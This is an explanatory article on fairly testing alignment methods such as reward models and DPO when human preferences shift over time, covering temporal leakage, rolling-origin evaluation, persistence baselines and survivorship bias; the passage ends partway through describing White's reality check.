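# Testing alignment methods fairly when human preferences change over time

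## Changing preferences and the problem of a fair test

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people want. For language models, developers mostly do this with human judgments. People compare two responses to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they chose. Developers then score the model on comparisons held back from training. Both steps usually treat the comparisons as one pool, regardless of date. But people's preferences change, and when they do, how an evaluator divides the pool into training and test data can determine which method looks better. Most of the known remedies come from forecasters, who faced this problem earlier because they also judge methods on data that shift over time.

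Suppose a company collects the same number of comparisons between a detailed answer and a concise one each month for two years. Raters choose the detailed answer 70% of the time in the first year and the concise answer 70% of the time throughout the second. An engineer shuffles all 24 months together, then trains two methods on four fifths of the data and tests them on the rest. One method takes the date of each comparison into account and the other ignores it. The date-aware method learns from the training data that preferences switched after month 12, and it ranks the chosen answer higher in 70% of the test comparisons. The date-blind method learns only that the two answers are equally popular overall, and it gets about 50%.

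But to predict a comparison from month 13, the date-aware method used comparisons from months 14 to 24, which had not happened yet. With only the first year's data, both methods would have predicted that the detailed answer would be preferred and been right 30% of the time in month 13, so the 20-point advantage would not have existed then. The date-aware method might have gained some of that advantage later in the second year, but the shuffled test cannot show how much.

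### How comparisons train a model

Preference data show which of two or more responses a person, or a model standing in for people, preferred. A typical record contains a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but no date, even though large collections take time to gather. For the *Llama 2* language models (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

Most methods connect such records to a score through the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each response *a* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward r(x, a), and the chance that a person prefers *a* to *b* depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

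P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 0.85 gives 70%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Since r does not depend on the date, if the model were true, the order of the comparisons would carry no information and a random split would be fair.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted one to people's choices between video clips of one to two seconds, and trained agents in Atari games and simulated robotics to maximise the reward it predicted. Reward models for language models are trained in much the same way, by adjusting the network so that the responses people chose get higher scores than the ones they rejected. The usual measure is reward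 accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which a model ranks the preferred response higher. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward-model quality, observed that few earlier alignment papers had reported the performance of the reward models they relied on. Accuracy should be compared with the score from random guessing, which is 50% on *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of response pairs, but 25% on *RewardBench 2* (2025), where the model must pick one correct response out of four. Disagreement among raters also limits accuracy. If people choose the detailed answer 70% of the time, even the true reward scores only 70%.

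Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual training goal of earning a high reward without moving far from a reference model. The best policy π for that goal has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives r(x, a) = β log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π_ref is the reference model and β sets how strongly training keeps π close to it. The prompt term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, so a developer can fit the language model to the comparisons directly. Each update makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger where the model currently has the order wrong. When the data come from two periods, the better the model matches the new preferences, the more strongly each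 contradictory old record pulls it back toward the old ones.

### When the reward depends on the date

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the reward depend on time as well, writing r(x, a, t):

P(a preferred to b at time t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t)).

Preferences are non-stationary when this probability changes with t, so the same comparison can get a different answer later. The time-dependent model predates its use on language models. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) traces it to Fahrmeir and Tutz, who applied it to sports results in 1994, and notes its role in the Glicko rating system.

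A method that ignores t fits a single reward difference to the preferences of both years. In the example, the true difference in reward between the detailed and the concise answer is +0.85 in the first year and −0.85 in the second. Over the two years together, raters choose each answer 50% of the time, so the best single difference is zero, the same as if they had chosen at random. Son and colleagues describe this effect when they write that unmodelled changes appear as label noise, that is, as random error in the recorded answers. The method begins to make worse predictions well before the two years are up. At the end of month 16, the data cover twelve months of the old preference and four of the new, and the detailed answer still leads with 60% of the choices. The method therefore continues to predict that raters will choose the detailed answer, and is wrong 70% of the time in month 17.

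Real label noise exists too, and reward models often allow for it. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This is sensible for slips, which happen at any date, but applied to a change of taste, it would treat part of the newest evidence as error. Son and colleagues instead give older comparisons less weight in training. Some developers discard them. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its reward models on all the preference data available at each round but used only the latest batches for DPO. Changing taste may not be the reason, since newer batches also compare responses from newer models.

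Preferences can change gradually (drift) or suddenly (a break). A regime is a period of roughly stable preferences, bounded by drift or breaks. The distinction matters for testing because last month's answers remain a fair guide to next month's under slow drift, but after a break they are misleading until enough new data arrive.

Statisticians have models for both. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, assumed smooth change. To estimate the scores at time t, they averaged the comparisons over time, giving those near t the most weight, and then fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The weights are symmetric, so comparisons from after t count as much as equally distant ones from before. This works for studying past rankings, but a forecaster at time t could not compute the same estimate because the later comparisons would not yet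 exist.

In *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022) instead assumed that scores stay constant between jumps at unknown dates. Their method is guaranteed to find the jumps only if the number of comparisons between jumps, multiplied by the square of the jump's size, exceeds a threshold, so a jump half as large requires four times as many comparisons. The threshold also rises with the number of jumps and the number of items compared, and they conjecture that the condition is close to the best possible. Small or short-lived changes in taste may therefore be hard to date even in hindsight, let alone while they are happening.

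### Changes in the people and changes in the questions

Raters' answers can shift overall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one group of raters chooses the detailed answer 80% of the time and another chooses it 40% of the time, and neither group's tastes change. If the first group supplies three quarters of the answers one year and one quarter the next, the overall share falls from 70% to 50%. Son and colleagues count such a change in the audience as a cause of preference shift. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to match whoever is answering now, but misleading for one who wants to know whether people's preferences have changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, also lists instructions, fatigue and interface design as things that alter judgments.

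The answers and prompts used in a comparison can change as well. In the *Llama 2* data, the share of near-ties rose sharply over the weekly batches, while strong preferences became rarer. Meta attributes this to improvements in its models, which meant that raters increasingly faced two good answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented long-term shifts in what users ask on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. In a simulation, it found that such shifts could reorder the ranking when the site retired a model partway through.

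Holding the compared items fixed removes some of these explanations. Chen (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions did not change. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the share averaged 17.1% overall. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Voters became harder to please without changing which model they favoured, so whether preferences changed depends on whether one measures absolute verdicts or comparisons.

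A stricter test is to ask the same people the same question again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had 404 people decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Because this figure includes repeats within a single session, it mixes slips with changes of mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also found systematic inconsistencies in annotators' scores for very similar prompts in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. An evaluator who counts every reversal as a new preference will therefore overestimate how much preferences have changed.

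A rater's answer may also change because they have learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate chatbot conversations immediately and again about 44 hours later, after a related email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 paired ratings, falling in 32. One participant had passed on a workplace policy from ChatGPT, then heard from a colleague that it no longer applied. The study shows that delayed ratings can differ, but it is weaker evidence of how much, because it had so few participants and trust was the only one of five listed dimensions to pass the usual significance threshold (p = 0.045). Repetitive labelling may also shift the labeller's own preferences; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists how it does so as an open question.

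### What a method is supposed to achieve

After establishing that preferences changed, an evaluator still has to define how a good method should respond. If the goal is to match current preferences, the test comparisons should come from the current regime and be as recent as possible. Old comparisons are then useful only for training.

Testing how well a model predicts later preferences requires data from further ahead, with results reported separately for each distance. Keswani and colleagues trained a model of each participant on one session and measured its errors on later answers in batches of ten. For the 153 people who were least consistent, both in their repeated answers and in the models fitted to successive sessions, errors rose significantly with distance from the training data in three of four cases. A single average over all later sessions would have hidden this increase.

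A developer may instead want to keep earlier behaviour while the model learns new preferences. The test then checks the model against the answers to old comparisons after each update. This works well when the old and new lessons concern different things, such as safety rules and writing style, but not when they concern the same thing. In the two-year example, a model that fully adopts the concise style scores 70% on second-year comparisons and 30% on first-year ones. A test of retention would count the 30% as forgetting, while a test of current fit would count the same behaviour as success. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning (training a model in stages on new data), makes the general point that old facts are usually worth remembering, but old preferences may conflict with new ones, and someone must decide which to preserve.

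That decision depends on values, and no way of splitting the data can settle it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food anyway. There are reasons to follow either her earlier preference or her latest one. The researchers compared eight formal ways to decide which of a person's evaluations should count, including the initial, current and final ones. They found drawbacks in all eight, partly because an AI system can influence what people come to prefer.

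The same question arises in the kidney study, where there was no such influence. Many participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. If they were tired, a system should arguably follow their earlier, fuller judgments, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. In either case, a method that followed the later answers would score higher on a test using the final session.

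### Origin, horizon and temporal leakage

After choosing the aim, an evaluator needs to set the dates of the test. The origin is the date treated as the present, and a method may use only information available by then. The horizon is the time between the origin and the test data. In the example, both methods score 30% with an origin at the end of month 12 and a horizon of one month. With the same horizon and an origin at the end of month 18, a method trained only on the latest six months would score 70%, while the date-blind method would stay at 30% because two thirds of its pool still reflects the old taste.

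Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the origin improves a method's score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, state that when a model predicts the future, its test set should contain nothing dated before the training set. The shuffled split breaks this rule. Following the rule is necessary but does not prevent all leakage, since a researcher can keep the records in order and still choose a method's settings after seeing the test period. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for checking the data behind recommender systems, defines leakage more broadly, to include any information used in training that would be unavailable at prediction time. It also warns that later records can reveal drift in users' preferences even without direct leakage.

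Training on data from the future does not help every method. The date-blind method would have scored 70% on first-year test comparisons if trained only on first-year data, but the shuffle mixed in second-year data and lowered its score to about 50%. In *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared four methods on real data about films, music, electronics and local businesses. Adding more future data to the training set sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and the ranking of the methods changed with the amount added.

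The size of the error also varies from one date to another. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks, compared random splits with tests on future days. It measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one. At one date, the random split overstated the AUC of all three models by about 0.014 relative to the nearest future day. At a second date, the difference was below 0.001 in either direction. An evaluator who had checked only the second date would have concluded that random splits did not distort AUC.

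## Testing forecasts from many starting dates

Forecasters have traditionally avoided shuffling by holding back the last stretch of a series, fitting each method to everything before it, and scoring the predictions on that stretch. This keeps the future out of the training data but tests each method from only one origin. If the held-back months are calm, a method that copes badly with change looks as good as one that copes well. If those months come soon after a break, a method with a short memory may look better than it would in most other periods.

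*Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) pointed out that researchers had paid attention to their choice of series and error measures but had not formally analysed how to set up the test, which made their studies hard to replicate and compare. For a single series, Tashman recommended moving the forecast origin forward, re-estimating the model as it moves, and using several test periods. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) names Armstrong and Grohman as among the first to describe the idea, in 1972.

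### Fixed and rolling origins

With a fixed origin, the evaluator forecasts every later date from the same point. If a 24-month series has its origin at the end of month 21, the evaluator gets only one forecast each for one, two and three months ahead. In rolling-origin evaluation, the evaluator moves the origin forward and repeats the test, and so gets several forecasts at each distance, made under different conditions.

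Each time the origin moves, some of the old test data become past data, and the evaluator must decide how the model may use them. Refitting, which Tashman calls recalibration, estimates the model's parameters again. Updating keeps the parameters fixed and supplies the new observations as inputs. Suppose a model predicts next month's share of votes for the detailed answer as 0.9 times this month's share plus a constant. Updating inserts the newest share, while refitting also re-estimates the 0.9. An ordinary reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input, so updating has no effect on it. Using the new data requires retraining the model or redesigning it to take recent comparisons as input too.

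Bergmeir (2013), in *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting*, reports Tashman's view that refitting probably gives better results, but considers updating the normal case in practice, because experts typically build a model once and refitting can take a lot of resources. A sensible test uses whichever schedule the developer will follow after release.

The evaluator must also decide how far back the training data go. An expanding window keeps everything from the first month to the origin, while a fixed-length window keeps only the latest *w* months. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding windows for short series, because every observation matters, and note that an evaluator can start with one and switch to a fixed length later. According to Bergmeir, fixed-length windows may have a noticeable advantage only if old values disturb the fit. Old comparisons do disturb the fit after preferences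 change, but a shorter window leaves fewer comparisons to learn from.

The full procedure, for an origin T, a horizon of H months and an optional gap of g months between training and test data, runs as follows:

1. Sort the comparisons by date. Choose the origins, H, g and the candidate settings before looking at any results.
2. At the first origin, set aside everything dated after T.
3. Tune each method inside the remaining data. Pick an earlier, inner origin, train on the data before it, score each candidate setting on the data between it and T, and keep the best.
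4. Refit each method with its chosen setting on the data up to T that its window allows.
5. Score all methods, including a persistence baseline, on the same comparisons from months T + g + 1 to T + g + H. Record each month separately.
6. Move to the next origin and repeat steps 2 to 5.
7. Report the score at every origin as well as the average.

Repeating step 3 at each origin keeps later months from influencing the settings.

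### An example with four origins

In a version of the earlier 24-month example with a later break, raters choose the detailed answer 70% of the time through month 16 and the concise answer 70% of the time from month 17. An engineer tests three methods from the ends of months 12, 15, 18 and 21, each time on the following three months.

The pooled method is the date-blind method described earlier, trained on all data up to the origin. The windowed method trains on only the latest three months or the latest twelve. The engineer chooses the window by training both versions on data ending three months before the origin and testing them on the remaining three months. She keeps the version that scores better, or the twelve-month version if they tie. The persistence baseline predicts whichever answer was more popular in the last month before the origin. Each month has enough comparisons that chance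 variation in the monthly shares is negligible.

| Origin (end of month) | Test months | Pooled | Windowed | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13–15 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 15 | 16–18 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 18 | 19–21 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 21 | 22–24 | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Average | | 43% | 53% | 63% |

When the forecasts start from month 12, the methods tie because nothing changes during the test period. They tie again from month 15, although the break now falls inside the test period. All three are right 70% of the time in month 16 and 30% in months 17 and 18, which averages 43%. The break could not be predicted from the data up to month 15, so the low score doesn't show a weakness of any one method.

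The methods first differ at month 18, after two months of the new preference. The persistence baseline predicts the answer preferred in month 18 and is right 70% of the time. The pooled method keeps predicting the detailed answer, which still has 66% of the choices in the pooled data. The windowed method also fails, because the detailed answer still leads in its twelve-month window. The engineer chose between three-month and twelve-month windows by testing models trained through month 15 on months 16 to 18. Neither training window contained any of the new preference, so both versions scored the same, and the tie went to twelve months. A three-month window would have scored 70% at month 18, but using knowledge of the break to choose it would be oracle tuning. By month 21, the tuning data clearly favour the short window, and the method recovers.

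A single test from month 21 would show the windowed method beating the pooled one by 40 points and matching persistence. It would not show that the windowed method took longer to recover than persistence, the simplest rule, that the pooled method did equally well before the break, or that all three lost accuracy when the break came. The averages are less informative than the rows because they depend on how many origins fall soon after a break. With ten more origins in stable periods, the three averages would be much closer. A test on real data would also need a significance test and a check that the ranking holds for other window lengths.

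Starting dates one month apart would give ten forecasts at each distance instead of four. They would also show that persistence recovers by the end of month 17, after one month of new data, whereas the pooled method keeps predicting the detailed answer until the end of month 32.

### Why every test needs a persistence baseline

The windowed method would look like a success without the last column of the table. In forecasting, persistence means predicting that every later value will equal the last observed one. It is the best forecast for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise. Daily exchange rates are approximately random walks.

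Hewamalage and colleagues found that many machine-learning papers on exchange rates omitted the persistence baseline. One of these papers introduced Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting, and compared it with other elaborate models. When Hewamalage and colleagues added persistence to the same test, it was the most accurate at every horizon. Its mean squared error at 96 days was 0.078, against 0.197 for Autoformer in the original paper and 0.149 in their rerun. At 720 days, persistence had an error of 0.817, against 1.447 for Autoformer in the original paper and 1.552 in the rerun. Autoformer also needed hours of computation on an ordinary processor, while persistence needs essentially none.

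A later model, FiLM, had a reported error of 0.727 at 720 days, which would beat persistence. Hewamalage and colleagues ran its published code five times and got errors between 1.100 and 1.491. They list eight more papers that used the same exchange-rate data without the persistence baseline. Once a field adopts a flawed set-up to keep results comparable, each new paper repeats the flaw.

The baseline also needs the same information as the methods it is compared with. On one monthly series, Hewamalage and colleagues measured a root mean squared error of 29.93 for exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method. The error for persistence was 37.10 when it repeated the last value before the test period throughout, but 31.23 when it used each new value as the forecast origin moved forward. Updating the baseline this way reduced the apparent advantage of exponential smoothing from 7.17 to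 1.30.

Persistence is too weak a baseline for a series with regular cycles. Informer, a neural network whose paper won an award at a leading AI conference, was originally compared only with a statistical model without seasonal terms, on data with strong daily and yearly patterns. A seasonal version of that statistical model had an error of 0.140 on electrical transformer temperatures, about half of Informer's 0.269. If preferences varied with the seasons, the equivalent baseline would be the preference from the same season a year earlier.

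Applying persistence to preference data takes care because single answers are noisy. In the example, repeating the last single choice would be right only 58% of the time within a stable regime (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% for repeating the last month's majority choice. Free-form responses also rarely recur, so there may be no earlier answer to the same comparison. An evaluator can instead assume that a recognisable kind of response, such as the concise one, will stay as popular as it was, or keep using the reward model from the previous starting date. Comparing a retrained model with the previous one shows directly whether the new data helped.

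### When cross-validation is good enough

Rolling origins make limited use of scarce data because the earliest records, months 1 to 12 in the example, never serve as test data. Cross-validation avoids this by dividing the records into, say, five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test set once. The standard version assigns records to parts at random. A blocked version makes each part a continuous stretch of time, although the training data can still include records from after the test period.

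Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, tested how well six procedures estimate the errors of four forecasting methods. They withheld the last fifth of each of 80 simulated and 29 real series as an unknown future and made the estimates from the remaining data. On the real series, the median root mean squared error in the withheld part exceeded the estimate by 6.1% for random cross-validation, 4.6% for blocked cross-validation and 6.0% for a single test on the final block of the remaining data. Random cross-validation was therefore about as optimistic as a test in strict time order.

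Estimates from a single test set varied more than those from cross-validation, whether that set was the final block, an earlier block or one random part. Cross-validation was therefore steadier because it repeats the test, which testing from rolling origins also does. Bergmeir and Benítez recommended blocked cross-validation as the standard procedure, along with a check that the series is stationary.

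That condition limits how far their results apply to changing preferences. They simulated only stationary series and excluded real ones that failed a stationarity test. In such data the end of a series behaves like the middle, so a model gains little advantage from training on later records. Their study supports cross-validation within a period of stable preferences, for example to choose a reward model's settings, but not across a break in preferences.

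Hewamalage and colleagues add that random cross-validation is valid if the model predicts from a fixed number of recent values and captures the pattern well enough that its errors are uncorrelated. They recommend it mainly for short series, after removing any trend or seasonal pattern. For non-stationary data they generally prefer rolling origins, and cite experiments in which tests that kept the time order did better, though they criticise those experiments for using models that couldn't handle the non-stationarity. They also warn that if a break comes after all the available data, rolling origins will grossly underestimate future errors too. An engineer at the end of month 15 who had tested from month 12 would have expected 70% accuracy and got 43%.

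A study of human labels is closer to the problem of preference data. In *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018) used about 1.4 million tweets in 13 languages that native speakers had labelled negative, neutral or positive. They trained a classifier on the first 10,000 tweets in a language and scored it on the next 10,000, then trained on the first 20,000, and so on, for 138 tests in all. They measured agreement with the human labels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

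They then checked how well six procedures could predict these scores from the training data alone. Random cross-validation was too optimistic by a median of 0.046, and the better version of blocked cross-validation by 0.009. Three procedures that always tested on later tweets were too pessimistic, by 0.020 to 0.031. Random cross-validation was significantly worse than blocked cross-validation, but the best blocked and time-ordered procedures did not differ significantly.

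Some of those medians summarize results that varied widely from test to test. In Portuguese, where the topics changed radically, alpha fell from 0.428 in the fourth test to 0.183 in the fifth. It did not pass 0.428 again until the twelfth, when the classifier had 120,000 tweets to learn from. A single test at the last origin would have given an alpha of 0.472 and would not have shown the earlier drop.

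### Leaving a gap after the training data

Even when data are kept in time order, test data that directly follow the training data can be too easy to predict. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) studied models that learn from a stream of data. Researchers in this field often score a model on the very next items before it trains on them. The study used two streams of photographs in time order. One had 460,000 pictures of landmarks in 10,788 classes, and the other had 39 million pictures to sort into about 700 locations.

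A "blind" classifier that never saw the pictures was right 50% of the time on landmarks by repeating the previous label. Random guessing would score 0.01%. On locations, it was right 17% of the time by predicting the most common of the last ten labels, compared with 2% for guessing. Neighbouring items often had the same label, perhaps because people upload several pictures of one place together.

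Hammoud and colleagues then built a method to exploit this. OverAdapt trains only the final layer of a pretrained network, always on the newest pictures. It scored 82% on the next landmarks and 27% on the next locations, but only 5% and 1% on test pictures from the whole history of the stream. A network all of whose layers were trained on pictures drawn evenly from the past did worse on the next items, at 34% and 14%, but better on the whole history, at 42% and 18%.

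As a remedy, they proposed near-future accuracy, which skips some items before testing. They chose the shortest gap at which the blind classifier did about as badly as guessing, because a longer gap would have added more real change between training and test data. The gap was 256 pictures for landmarks and 16,384 for locations. On landmarks, the ranking of the methods reversed, because accuracy fell by about 70% for those that trained on the newest pictures and stayed about the same for those that drew on the whole past.

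The blind classifier is a persistence baseline, meaning it predicts that recent labels will repeat. This repetition is useful if a product only has to label the next upload, but it is a distraction if the aim is to recognise landmarks in new conditions, as Hammoud and colleagues intend. Preference data could produce the same effect if one rater judges several responses to the same prompt in a row, or if a batch contains many similar prompts. A gap at least as long as a rating session or batch would prevent much of this.

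But a gap also changes which period the test covers. In the 24-month example, a one-month gap after month 15 would move the test from months 16–18 to months 17–19, and every method's score would fall from 43% to 30%. Evaluators therefore need to report both the gap and the horizon.

### The cost of retraining at every origin

In the example, the windowed method needs three training runs per origin, two to choose the window and one for the final fit. A single test therefore takes three runs, four origins take twelve, and monthly origins take thirty. This is trivial for a Bradley–Terry model with a few parameters, but not for a language model. The 14 weekly batches of *Llama 2* comparisons would allow 13 weekly origins, which would require at least 13 training runs for each reward model being compared, even without tuning.

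The simplest way to reduce the amount of training is to space the starting dates further apart, though this risks missing a short-lived regime. Another way is to continue training the model from the previous starting date instead of training a new one from scratch. This uses no future data and may be what the developer would do anyway. But a model trained in stages can behave differently from one trained on all the data at once, so the results apply only to staged training.

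Evaluators can also leave most of the network fixed. Hammoud and colleagues tested two such methods with a limit of one training step per batch. One compared each new picture with its nearest neighbours among stored ones, and the other trained only the final layer. They had the best near-future accuracy on landmarks, at 29% and 21%. With ten steps per batch, however, a method that trained the full network led with 38%. Substitutes that use less computation can therefore change the ranking, so they are better suited to narrowing down the candidates than to choosing the best one. A fixed network may also have learned from text written after the forecast's starting date.

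Whatever the budget, it should be the same for all methods. Otherwise a method may win because it trained for longer rather than because it handles change better. That study kept the budget equal by giving methods with extra overhead fewer training steps.

Scoring a model usually takes far less compute than training it, so an evaluator can test each trained model on every later month, not just the next three. In the example, the model from month 12 would score 70% for four months and 30% for the remaining eight. These scores show how long a model stays useful without retraining.

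## How future information enters a test

Even when an evaluator sorts comparisons by date, an early record can contain later information. Someone may have relabelled it since, or kept it in the dataset only because of what happened afterwards. The evaluator may also have chosen the method's settings after seeing the test period. Economists and finance researchers have found these problems in data on output, funds and share prices. Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have also found that training data can precede the test data for each user and still include other users' later records. The same mechanisms apply to preference data, though the effects may differ in size.

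### Revised data and newer judges

Governments publish early estimates of economic output and then revise them for years. An economist who tests a forecasting method on today's figures for 1975 gives it numbers that nobody had in 1975. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes a data set that avoids this problem. For every quarter since November 1965, it holds a "vintage", a snapshot of each series as it stood on the 15th of the quarter's middle month. The August 1968 vintage, for example, contains the figures from 1947 to the second quarter of 1968 that were available in print that day. Dating the revisions took much of the work, because the publications that listed them did not always give their own release dates. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which maintains the data set, now also offers the first, second and third published values of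 selected series.

Some revisions are large. In the 1995 vintage, US business investment grew by 5.7% a year from the end of 1989 to the end of 1994. In the 1999 vintage, the figure for the same period was 2.7%, largely because statisticians had changed how they adjust for prices.

To see whether this matters for forecasting, Croushore and Stark predicted output growth over the next four quarters, starting from each quarter in turn. Their model used only the last four values of growth. One run used the vintage available at each date, and the other used the August 1999 vintage throughout. When they compared the forecasts with the August 1999 figures, the root mean squared error was 2.38 with the data of the time and 2.40 with the revised data, so the revised data gave no advantage overall. Within separate five-year periods, the two runs differed more, by around 0.2. Croushore and Stark suspected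 that other kinds of model would be more sensitive to revisions. They cite a 1991 study by Diebold and Rudebusch, which found that an index of leading indicators predicted industrial production much worse in real time than it did after revision.

The choice of figures to score against had a larger effect. The errors were 2.67 and 2.70 against the values published a year after the forecast period, and 2.80 and 2.85 against the last values before the next comprehensive revision. Each change of target moved both errors by a similar amount, so the difference between them barely changed. A method must learn only from the figures available at the forecast origin, but an evaluator can score it against later figures if they report which ones they used.

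Preference data can also change after it is collected. A company may ask new raters to relabel old comparisons, rewrite the rubric (the instructions for judging responses), or have a newer reward model or AI judge score old responses. The responses and their dates stay the same, but the labels follow a later standard.

Suppose that, as in one version of the two-year example, raters switch from the detailed to the concise answer after month 16. In month 20, the company asks its current raters to relabel the comparisons from months 13 to 15, and overwrites the old labels. An engineer then runs a test from the end of month 15. Because most labels in month 15 now favour the concise answer, the persistence baseline predicts that answer for months 16 to 18 and is right 57% of the time. The pooled and windowed methods still learn mostly from old labels and score 43%. With the original labels, all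 three methods score 43%, so relabelling gives the persistence baseline a 13-point lead and makes it look as if it can predict the switch.

An AI judge that learned its standard from comparisons made after the origin can cause the same problem if it labels the training data. If it labels only the test data, it holds all methods to the same later standard, although a method trained on labels from the same judge would have an advantage. Replacing the judge partway through a dataset creates a different problem, because the change in standard can look like a break in people's preferences. The new price adjustment likewise made investment growth look slower when only the measurement had changed.

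The remedy is to store each label with its date and the versions of the judge and rubric used, and to keep old labels when new ones are added. An evaluator can then rebuild what was available at any origin. If the old labels are gone, it is safest to start testing from the date of the last relabelling.

### Records that lasted to the end

Many databases of mutual funds list only the funds that still exist. Funds tend to close after doing badly, so the survivors' past returns overstate what investors in all funds earned. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) measured this survivorship bias in 2,071 US equity funds from 1962 to 1995, 725 of which had disappeared by the end of the period. Those 725 had earned about 4% a year less than the survivors.

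The bias rose from 0.07% a year in one-year samples to about 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. Sample length matters because US funds seem to close after several poor years rather than after a single bad one. In a survivors-only sample, the latest year's return has counted towards only one decision about closure, while an earlier year's return has counted towards several. Longer samples contain more of those earlier years, so the selection is stronger.

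Survivorship can also distort conclusions about which funds are good. Brown et al. (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that it can make past performance appear to predict future performance. Among funds that take large risks, for instance, the ones that lose badly disappear, and those that remain have mostly done well throughout. But in Carhart and colleagues' data, keeping only survivors weakened the evidence that good performance persists. The effect depends on how funds disappear. Survivorship can also distort comparisons between types of fund, because some types close more often. Aggressive growth funds disappeared at a rate of 4.5% a year and long-term growth funds at 2.9%.

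Preference data may include only survivors, such as users who were still active at the end of data collection, prompts that remain in the latest version of a benchmark, or questions that a survey asked every year. If a survey drops questions once nearly everyone agrees on them, the remaining questions may understate how far opinion moved.

Suppose 60% of a company's users choose the detailed answer over the concise one 90% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 40% of the time. Together they choose it 70% of the time. The first group leaves after month 12, and the detailed answer's share falls to 40%. A method that uses only the latest month's data switches to the concise answer once it has the data from month 13, and is then right 60% of the time. The pooled method still includes a year of comparisons from the users who left, so it keeps predicting the detailed answer and is right 40%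 of the time.

If the evaluator keeps only users who were active in month 24, their share is 40% from the start, and both methods score 60% in every month of the second year. The filter hides the shift and removes the advantage of the method that could handle it. With fewer comparisons per month, the pooled method might even win, because it averages over more data.

To avoid this, the evaluator should select users, prompts and questions using only what was known at the origin, and keep those that later disappear for as long as they last. Minimum-activity filters can also let in future information, which is easy to overlook. Ji and colleagues followed common practice and kept only Yelp users and businesses with at least ten interactions over the whole ten years of data. This count includes activity after the test date, so even their run without future training data depended slightly on the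 future.

### Settings chosen after the fact

Data snooping means using the same data more than once to choose or judge a model. Anyone who tries enough methods on one stretch of history will find some that did well by luck. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compared this to a stock-market newsletter scam. The swindler tells half the recipients that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who got the correct prediction. After several months, a sizeable group has received only correct predictions. White considered data snooping almost unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study.

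White's test asks whether the best of many models beats a benchmark by more than such a search would produce by luck. For model k, let f_k be the benchmark's error minus the model's error on one test date. The null hypothesis is that no model is better on average:

max over k of E(f_k) ≤ 0.

The test then proceeds by resampling:

1. Average f_k over the n test dates for each model, multiply by √n, and call the largest result V.
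2. Draw a new sample of n dates from the test period, in runs of neighbouring dates so that the sample keeps the dependence between them. Use the same dates for every model.
3. Compute each model's average on the new dates, subtract its original average, multiply by √n and record the largest result. The subtraction removes any real advantage and leaves only chance variation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of these maxima that exceed V.

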